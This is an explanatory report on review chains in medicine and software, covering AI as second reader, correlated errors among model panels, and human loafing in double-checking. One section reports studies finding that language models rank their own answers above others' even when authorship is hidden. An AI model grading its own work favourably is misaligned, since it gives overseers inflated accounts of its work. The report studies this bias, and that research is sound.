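# How people and AI systems divide checking and review in high-stakes information work

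## Review chains and where AI fits in them

A review chain is the sequence of people and automated systems that check a piece of work before it takes effect. Hospitals, law firms, publishers and software companies all use review chains, and until recently people did most of the checking. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of it, either in place of a person or alongside one.

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, for example, invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers examine each woman's images in turn, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests or return her to routine screening. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (current version September 2024), requires the second reading. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader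 or a small panel makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall (Warren, Venton and colleagues, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026). Each checker in the chain, human or automated, is called a layer.

A layer can fail in two ways. It can miss a real error or target, here a cancer, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a sound item as faulty. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that a checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it passes. Both numbers are needed to describe a checker because real targets are usually rare. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives a rate of three to five cancers per 1,000 screening cases. At four per 1,000, a group of 10,000 women would include 40 with cancer, and someone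 who passed every woman without opening the images would be right 99.6% of the time with a sensitivity of zero. A hypothetical reader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 36 of the 40 cancers, miss four, and recall about 498 healthy women. About 14 in every 15 recalls would be false alarms, even though both of the reader's scores look respectable.

An information task is one that produces a judgement or a document, such as reading a mammogram, diagnosing a patient, filing a legal brief or changing a program's code. It is high-stakes when errors have serious consequences, and the errors that matter most are often rare and hard to see afterwards. Rare errors are harder to catch because people tend to overlook what they seldom find. Cymek notes that airports counter this by inserting fake threat images into the X-rays that baggage screeners look at.

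False alarms also tend to come to light sooner than misses. In breast screening, further tests will usually expose a false alarm, but a missed cancer may surface only when the woman develops symptoms or at her next screen three years later. Warren and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to count such cases. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a developer describes an AI-written repair that fixed one fault in an email product and introduced another, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in. An organisation that judges its review chain by the errors it hears about will therefore tend to undercount misses.

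### How the layers connect

In parallel checking, two people work on the task at the same time, like two pilots monitoring an autopilot. In sequential checking, one follows the other. Double reading of mammograms and the baggage check that Cymek describes are both sequential. The second mammogram reader examines every case, but the second baggage screener examines only the items that the first one flagged, and so can remove false alarms but cannot catch what the first one missed. Arbitrators have the same limit. According to *Breast screening*, they can raise specificity but not the sensitivity of the earlier readings. They can lower sensitivity, though, by overruling a reader who correctly flagged a cancer.

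Arbitration also happens only when readers disagree, so if both miss the same cancer, nobody looks again. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of AI that reads photographs of the back of the eye, notes that in mixed teams, arbitration can correct an AI system's errors only where the human readers do not share them. How much an added check reduces errors depends heavily on how often the human readers and the AI make the same ones.

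Review chains also differ in whether the second checker sees the first one's verdict (open checking) or does not (blinded checking). NHS screening software offers blind reading as an option, but according to the guidance, the paperwork accompanying a case may reveal the first verdict, so a chain that counts as blinded may be open in practice. Open checking lets the second checker build on the first one's work, but it also leaves room for social loafing, where people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

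Code review is open by design and, unlike mammogram reading, works in a loop. An author submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the exchange continues until the reviewers accept the changes or someone abandons them.

### Why organisations add AI layers

Having two experts read every mammogram takes a lot of their time, and the UK is short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, puts the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans grew by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets them grew by 3.9%. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI in some form, but nearly three-quarters of those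 that use it to help interpret images report no effect on their workload so far.

The NHS has begun recruiting for EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted breast screening that will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

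An AI layer can add a check to a review chain that has no second reader. Primary care in Kenya often depends on clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who may have no senior colleague to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

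Software companies, by contrast, have adopted AI review because AI now writes code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer's load doubled, and within months of the goal being set, automated review covered more pull requests than human review.

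Using AI for review does not necessarily eliminate a backlog. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, and 82% had used AI for review. Those who had used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who had not. The most likely explanation, which the interviews support, is that developers turn to AI when they have a lot to review. Organizations disagree about how far to automate review. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, which instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code, and the open-source project Debian, whose guidelines require human review of every pull request.

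### Five places for an AI system

An AI system can act as a drafter, an independent second reader, a triage tool, a marker or a background checker. These roles differ in what the system receives, what it returns and who makes the decision.

An AI drafter receives a request and any source material and returns the work itself, such as a radiology report, a brief or a pull request. A person decides whether to use it. Drafting adds no check to the chain and may remove one, since people usually check their own writing as they go. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of respondents said that since AI-assisted writing began, they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said they met them less often. AI drafting is still uncommon in UK radiology, where 11% of departments use it for reports.

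An AI system used as an independent second reader receives the same case as the human reader and returns its own verdict, which counts as a vote. The Google system that Warren and colleagues studied takes four mammogram images, draws boxes around suspicious areas and scores each box. If the highest score passes a threshold, its verdict is to recall the patient. When the system and the human reader disagree, human arbitrators decide. In live use, the centre's staff would agree on the threshold, which affects how many cases need arbitration.

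The AI system is not an exact substitute for the second human reader. The Google system does not analyse a woman's earlier mammograms, which human readers can consult. It also cannot process some cases, such as women with implants, so those still need two people. When the system and the first reader both clear a case, only one person has looked at it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, also describes a variant without an arbitrator, in which a woman is recalled if either the radiologist or the AI system flags her case.

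Triage means using an AI score to decide how much human review a case gets. Sossavi and colleagues describe several rules for doing this. Under gatekeeping, the lowest-scoring cases get an automatic all-clear and people read the others. Decision referral also automatically recalls the highest-scoring cases. Under risk allocation, people read every case, with one reader for most cases and two for the riskiest. Where the rule clears or recalls a woman automatically, no person judges her images, and the people who chose the threshold have in effect made the decision in advance. In a milder use of AI scores, 26% of UK radiology departments flag urgent scans so that someone reads them sooner.

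A marker works during a clinician's own reading of an image, drawing attention to particular spots with boxes, circles or heat maps. The clinician makes the whole decision. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, covers this kind of software and treats triage devices as a separate class. It lists features that may affect how well clinicians perform with the marks, including their number, size and shape, and whether the clinician knows which abnormalities the software looks for. Timing also matters, because clinicians form an opinion without the marks only if they first read the image unaided.

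A background checker runs without being asked and interrupts when it detects a problem. Penda Health, a provider with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses one called AI Consult. It receives the notes a clinical officer enters during a visit and returns a red alert if its language model finds something incorrect or harmful in them. The officer may accept, modify or disregard the advice.

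*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version of AI Consult that waited for the clinician to press a button and choose one of four prompts. A help button is useful to clinicians who already have doubts, but a checker that runs in the background can also catch mistakes they make confidently. Because the background checker works from the notes, it cannot account for a symptom that nobody recorded. When no alert appears, the clinician also cannot tell whether the notes are sound or the checker has missed something.

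One tool can fill several of these places. Among developers who described how they use AI in review, 79% used it to understand a pull request, 46% had it generate comments and posted a selection, and 13% used it to rank pull requests by priority. Some (23%) let it post comments automatically, so the code's author might be the first person to read them.

### Accepting and rejecting AI output

Unless triage has removed people from a case altogether, someone has to accept or reject the AI system's output. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output that the person could have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct one.

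| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance, if the person could have rejected it | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance on AI can lead a reader to recall a healthy woman because of a wrong flag or miss a cancer because of a wrong all-clear. Under-reliance can cause the same errors, for instance when an arbitrator dismisses a correct flag and so misses a cancer.

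The table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the AI output. Suppose a reader has already missed a cancer, and the AI system then misses it too. The table would count that as over-reliance if the reader could have known better, even though the system didn't change the reader's judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used this simple classification, while ten used a stricter one that takes the first judgement into account. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the stricter version, in which over-reliance occurs only when a person who was right switches to the AI system's wrong answer. The stricter version measures the system's influence better, but it requires a record of the first judgement, which a chain doesn't produce if it shows AI marks from the start.

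Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. The usual goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system according to how reliable it is on the case at hand. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits the idea to Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, and adds that any test of it must count the correct output a reviewer leaves alone as well as the errors they catch. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

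Calibration requires more than a good average record. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time will do well overall but let through all of its errors. To do better, the person needs some clue to where the system is weak. For the Google mammography system, one clue might be the make of the X-ray machine, because Siemens equipment supplied 0.9% of the images in its training data but accounts for 16% of the machines in the NHS programme.

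## What an added check is worth when checkers share errors

Suppose a checker misses 30% of the serious errors in a set of documents, and the organisation adds a second checker who also misses 30%. If the two are independent, meaning that one missing an error does not change the odds that the other misses it, the second catches 70% of the errors the first missed. Only 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) escape both, so the pair catches 91%. A third independent checker with the same miss rate would raise that to 97.3%. Cymek gives these figures as the theoretical case for double checking, but warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent.

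More often their errors are correlated, meaning they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce. One reason is that some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose two checkers work separately, and each misses 10% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones. If half the errors are easy and half are hard, each checker misses 30% overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, so 13% of all errors escape, instead of the 9% expected if their mistakes were independent.

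Shared training, social loafing and seeing the first checker's verdict can all have the same effect.

### How shared misses shrink the gain

The correlation between two checkers' misses, written r, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses a share m of errors, the share that both miss is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the joint miss rate if the checkers' errors were independent, and the second is the extra due to correlation. The formula follows from scoring each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of that score is m(1 − m), and the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus m². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, and solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula.

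If each checker misses 30% of errors (m = 0.3) and the correlation between their misses is 0.4 (r = 0.4), both miss 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or 17.4%, of errors. The pair therefore catches 82.6% of errors, compared with 91% if their misses were independent. In the example with easy and hard errors, r is about 0.19.

The second checker catches 70% of all errors when working alone, but only 42% of the errors the first checker missed. In general, the share of the first checker's misses that the second one catches is (1 − m)(1 − r). A fully independent checker who caught only 42% of all errors would add just as much. An organisation choosing a second checker therefore needs to know how many of its first checker's misses each candidate catches, because the candidate with the best overall score may not catch the most of them.

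When the two checkers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the chance term becomes m₁m₂ and the extra term becomes r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)). The correlation r can fall below zero, for instance if one reviewer focuses on a report's figures and the other on its legal citations. Such a pair misses fewer errors than two independent checkers with the same miss rates.

### Either flags, or both flag

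The value of a second checker depends on false alarms as well as misses, because it will also flag some sound documents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents contain a serious error, and two checkers each flag 70% of those documents and 5% of the sound ones. The organisation can treat a document as suspect if either checker flags it, or only if both do.

| Rule | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of flagged documents with a real error |
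|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| Either flags, independent | 91 | 965 | 9% |
| Both flag, independent | 49 | 25 | 66% |
| Either flags, r = 0.4 | 83 | 777 | 10% |
| Both flag, r = 0.4 | 57 | 213 | 21% |

Most flags are false because real errors are rare, as in breast screening. If 1,000 of the 10,000 documents had contained an error, the same two independent checkers would have caught 910 of them and raised about 878 false alarms, so just over half of the flagged documents would have contained an error.

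Compared with one checker, the "either" rule catches 21 more errors but raises about 470 more false alarms, or 22 for each extra error caught. That may be a good trade if clearing a false alarm takes a minute and a missed error kills someone, but it is a bad one if every flag delays a payment by a week. The "both" rule instead misses 21 errors that the first checker had caught.

The last two rows assume that the checkers' false alarms are correlated to the same degree as their misses. Correlation then weakens the "both" rule most. Two independent checkers seldom flag the same sound document, so their agreement is good evidence of a real error. Checkers correlated at r = 0.4 do so more than eight times as often, and the share of flagged documents that contain a real error falls from 66% to 21%. An organisation that treats agreement as confirmation therefore relies on independence even more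 than one that acts on any flag.

Arbitration of disagreements falls between the two rules.

### The effective number of checkers

With more than two checkers, it helps to ask how many fully independent ones would carry as much information as the actual, correlated ones. For k checkers with an average correlation of r between their errors, the effective number is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for groups of respondents who resemble one another. Averaging k independent scores divides the variance by k, because chance errors partly cancel. When the scores are correlated, less of the error cancels, and the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)·r)/k times the variance of a single checker's score. The effective number is the number of independent scores that would give the same variance.

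When r is 0.4, two checkers count as 1.43 independent ones, and ten count as 2.17. However many more the organisation adds, the total stays below 1/r, which is 2.5. This effective number summarises how much averaging helps. It does not give the exact miss rate of a particular chain, but it does show when another checker of the same kind will add almost nothing.

### Nine models, about two votes

Companies increasingly use large language models to grade or check the output of other models, and some take the majority verdict of a panel of models. This approach relies on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty.

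Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far such panels are from independence. The panel had nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither (natural language inference). A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

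The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, for which the formula gives 2.18 effective votes (k = 9). All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item.

Kohli also simulated a panel in which each model kept its own pattern of mistakes but voted independently. The simulated panel's majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real panel's was right 72.0% of the time, barely ahead of its best single member at 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. But identifying the best model in advance requires items with known answers, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for someone who has none.

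All nine models agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity is some evidence that an answer is correct. But if the models' errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 5,000 items at the same accuracy, and here it was wrong about once in 11. Skipping human review whenever all nine models agreed would have let through 29 wrong answers.

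Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

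More complex ways of combining votes hardly helped. An established method that estimates each model's error pattern from the votes alone scored 70.7%, worse than a simple majority. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four sets of items, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which gives less weight to models whose errors overlap, did better on one set but fell below a simple majority on another. No weighting could have produced the right answer on the 51 items that every model got wrong, because no model had voted for it.

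Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three sets of items, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison is biased towards people because Kohli drew the ten human labels per item from a pool of 100 annotators, and the majority of that pool also defines the right answer. If most of the annotators made the same mistake, that mistake counts as the right answer, and any model that avoided it is marked wrong.

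The figure of two votes may not hold for professional review. It comes from short classification items, many of them ambiguous. Of the 51 items that all the models got wrong, 36 were in the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the answers marked wrong. On 179 clearer items, where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes rose to 2.67. A separate test, in which the models chose the better of two answers, gave 1.99. Neither task resembles searching a long contract for an omitted clause, where errors may be more or less correlated. Several of the nine models are also well behind current ones.

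### Whether better models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, found that models' errors become more correlated as the models improve. It compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. It also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions.

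When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in the set of 71 models, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the larger set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

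This measure matters when the second checker works out its own answer and compares, which is a different kind of checking from the one in the formulas above. If the second checker arrives at the same wrong answer, it confirms the error. The r in those formulas depends only on whether two checkers fail on the same item.

Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and some of the largest overstatements were for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was mistaken.

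Some of this agreement may reflect bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes such near-unanimous agreement to flaws in the test. When all the checkers give the same answer and it differs from the official one, the official answer is worth rechecking.

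### Models that review their own output

Shared errors should be worst when the same model drafts and reviews, because whatever led it to write a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake.

Current models rate their own work generously. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from a third of a place to nearly three places.

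A model that ranks its own answer first may be right, so it is important to compare its ranking with other models' rankings of the same answer. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above the competing ones 99.4% of the time, but the other models also ranked it first overall. It ranked itself about one place higher than they did, a smaller bias than that of three models with weaker answers.

Hiding the authors' names does not remove the bias, and it shrank slightly when Ansari and colleagues revealed them. The bias more likely arises because models rate familiar-looking text more highly. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in older open-weight models, which anyone can download. No model judged its own answers, but each gave answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave them. After the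 researchers adjusted for how predictable the judging model found the text, the statistical link between family and support fell by 61%.

The bias does not always change the conclusion. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond where children are at risk, had a panel of three models grade responses that included their own. The comparison between models stayed much the same whichever grader the researchers used, varying no more than it did between repeated runs. A bias of one place in eight will matter most when candidates are close in quality. The rankings in the study by Ansari and colleagues also do not show which judge was right, because the physicians' review of the answers is unfinished.

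Whether a model finds fewer errors in its own work matters more directly for a review chain. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by a different company's model together found 56.7%.

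The different model may simply have been a better reviewer. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and a cheap outside model did no better than the drafting model. Song also could not check the records of the drafting model's reviews against the model's raw output, and dropped one set of records whose origin was doubtful.

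Starting a fresh session also matters. In an earlier experiment on the same material, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared a review in a new session with a second review in the session that had produced the work. The score combined the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. The new session scored 28.6% and the repeated review scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the new session. Reviewing again in the same session therefore lowered the score, and opening a new session was a modest improvement at best.

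A reviewer that can change the work, not just comment on it, turns its false alarms into new errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had each model review the drafts and submit a final version without running the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
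|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex improved its own drafts considerably, so self-review can be useful. But when Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it made them worse overall. Only ten of the 116 drafts were faulty, and Codex fixed three of those while breaking 13 of the 106 sound ones. The fewer errors the drafts contain, the fewer false alarms it takes for a review to do more harm than good. Using a different model does not make up for a weaker reviewer whose changes take effect automatically.

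### Mixing people with AI

If AI systems share many of their errors, adding a person might help more than adding another AI system. The best evidence for this comes from medical diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases with a known diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers asked each of five language models for its five most likely diagnoses in each case.

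Doctors can describe the same disease in different words, so before pooling these answers the researchers matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. "HIV disease" and "HIV infection", for example, counted as one answer. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the person or model that gave the answer, added them up and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

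Suppose a physician and a model are given equal weight. The physician lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the model lists the clot first and heart failure second. The clot gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the pooled answer is the clot, although the physician had put it second.

The researchers set the weights using one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A weight grew with each correct answer, and grew more when the rest of the group was wrong. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases. Mixed groups generally did better even with equal weights.

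Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models pooled did better than 85% of physicians. Even so, adding one physician improved the results of each model and of the pooled five. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Mixed groups of physicians and models did best because people and models tended to make different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually first. When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models that were both wrong. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the correct diagnosis gets more support and rises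 to the top when the lists are pooled.

The errors were not independent, however. Cases that were hard for a model tended to be hard for physicians too. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed. This implies a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's misses and a model's, by the formula for unequal miss rates.

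Zöller and colleagues think the gains they found are probably an upper limit for clinical practice. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, so they may leave out the simplest and most common ones. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also much weaker than today's, so physicians had more to add.

A study with later models shows how that room can disappear. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and 42 orthopaedic physicians on written descriptions of 40 rare diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36 right. On each of the four cases it missed, most of the senior physicians and most of the less senior ones were also wrong, so a majority vote in either group would not have corrected its errors. The model was right on 13 cases that most physicians in both groups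 got wrong.

The physicians then saw the model's suggestions and diagnosed the same cases again. Average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3% among the senior physicians and from 42.2% to 68.8% among the others, and nobody replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. But both groups still averaged below the model's own 90%. The test was hard for the physicians because they had no images, physical examination or reference books, and their answers counted only if they named the exact disease. The model also missed only four of the forty cases, too few to establish how often people can correct a strong model's errors.

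### When the gain should appear

Whether a mixed chain beats its best member depends partly on how the organisation combines the verdicts. Under the "either" rule, which flags an item if either checker does, adding a second checker never reduces the number of errors caught and may increase it. The second checker is worth adding if it catches a fair share of the errors the first one misses and someone has time to clear the extra false alarms. A person who is weaker than the AI system overall can still be worth adding if the two miss different errors.

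A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member, even when the voters' errors are independent. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time on a yes/no question and two physicians are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the system alone. When both physicians disagree with the system, the system is still right in four cases out of five. If votes were weighted by accuracy, the system's answer would therefore always stand and the physicians would add nothing. They could help only if something identified the cases where they were more likely to be right than the system, such as their own confidence or a type of case on which the system is known to be weak.

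The diagnostic groups also had the advantage of answering an open question, where checkers who are wrong can be wrong in different ways. On a yes/no question, such as whether to recall a patient, two checkers who are both wrong have given the same answer. Pooling should therefore help more with open questions, such as what is wrong with a patient or why a program crashes, than with a decision to pass or reject. The physicians in the study by Zöller and colleagues also answered without seeing the models' answers. If people see the AI system's answer first, they may repeat its errors.

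An organisation can estimate the value of a second checker before paying for one by planting errors in a sample of documents, having both checkers review the sample separately, and counting how many of the first checker's misses the second catches. If it plants 100 errors and the first checker misses 30, the estimated share of those misses that the second catches will be accurate to within about 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a second checker who catches 42% of the misses from one who catches 70%, the rate expected if their errors were independent of the first checker's, but not to choose between two similar candidates.

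## How people's effort changes when someone else is also checking

The formulas for a second checker use a fixed miss rate for each person. In practice, a reviewer who knows that a colleague is checking the same work may search more or less carefully than someone working alone.

Research on social loafing goes back to 1913, when, according to Euronews (2023), the French agricultural engineering professor Max Ringelmann noticed it in a rope-pulling experiment. The psychologists Karau and Williams later argued that how hard people work on a shared task depends on how much they expect their own effort to affect a result they value. A checker can have several reasons to think their effort does not matter. If the organisation records only whether the pair caught an error, neither person gets individual credit for care or blame for carelessness. If the partner catches nearly everything, there is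 little left to find. And if both people do the same job, each can feel dispensable, which is less likely when one checks the figures and the other the citations.

Working with another checker can also increase effort. People often work harder at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present. They compete when each person's results are visible, and they may try harder to make up for a weak partner. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the reviewer was less reliable. A partner's reputation seems to matter less than their record. In a study of ultrasound images of a copper component, inspectors who were told that their colleague was highly experienced found as many flaws as inspectors who were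 not told this. Both groups could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

### Two people watching one system

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have run most of the experiments that measure checking effort directly. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing three tasks at once. In one task, an automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber and the action it would take, and participants could verify the report by opening two sets of readings. The system made 144 reports in about 48 minutes. Some participants were solely responsible for this task. The others believed that a crewmate at the next workstation was also doing it and that only the team's result would count.

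People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, and people with a crewmate checked 85 each. Two crewmates together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both had worked as hard as the people alone and chosen which reports to check independently, they would have covered about 137. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with a crewmate checked slightly less, so the gap between them widened.

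The automated system never failed in that experiment, so it measured how much people checked but not whether they caught failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek used a similar task in which the system sometimes failed. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and again the pair together did no better than one person. Other pairs were told to expect feedback on their individual performance. Each person in these pairs monitored about as well as someone working alone, and together they did better than one person. An earlier Berlin experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people loafed less when they expected individual feedback.

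The feedback came after the task, so it cannot have taught anyone to check better. People changed their behaviour because they knew someone would see their individual results. An organisation could do the same by planting errors and telling each reviewer how many they caught. A log of who approved each document is a weaker substitute because it identifies the reviewer without showing how well they checked.

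### Blinded and open checking

Cymek summarises experiments in which Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared blinded and open checking by two people in sequence. Participants again did several tasks at once, including a quality check on chemical products. When the checking was blinded, neither checker loafed. When it was open, second checkers saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner and did substantially less checking themselves. They missed more defects than people working alone and did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. The pairs still found more defects than individuals did.

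Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 grainy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F, much as a radiologist must tell a cancer from a harmless spot. Only one image in ten contained an E. Each image stayed blurred except where the participant moved the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of it they uncovered and how long they took.

The blinded version, with 60 participants, showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while a first and second checker combined found 71%, more than the roughly 64% expected from two people working independently at the solo rate. But each group had only about 20 people, which is enough to detect a large difference, not a modest one.

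The open version had 57 participants. Second checkers saw marks they believed their partner had made, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

| | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.62 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
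| First checker | 8.89 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second checker | 7.02 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| First and second combined | 16.04 | 6.06 | 4.28 |

Second checkers spent 21% less time on each image than first checkers. Much of that gap arose because first checkers, who knew a colleague would see their marks, took longer than people working alone, though this difference just missed statistical significance. Second checkers were not significantly faster than people working alone, so the experiment did not establish loafing in the strict sense. But when asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, second checkers tended to agree less than first checkers (5.2 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale), which suggests that some eased off deliberately.

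The combined scores come from people who didn't work together, since the second checkers were responding to scripted marks. A second search was still worthwhile because each person missed more than half of the targets, so even a slightly hurried second look found many new ones. In the chemical plant, one diligent person could verify nearly every report, which left a partner much less to add, and their other tasks gave both people a reason to skip checking.

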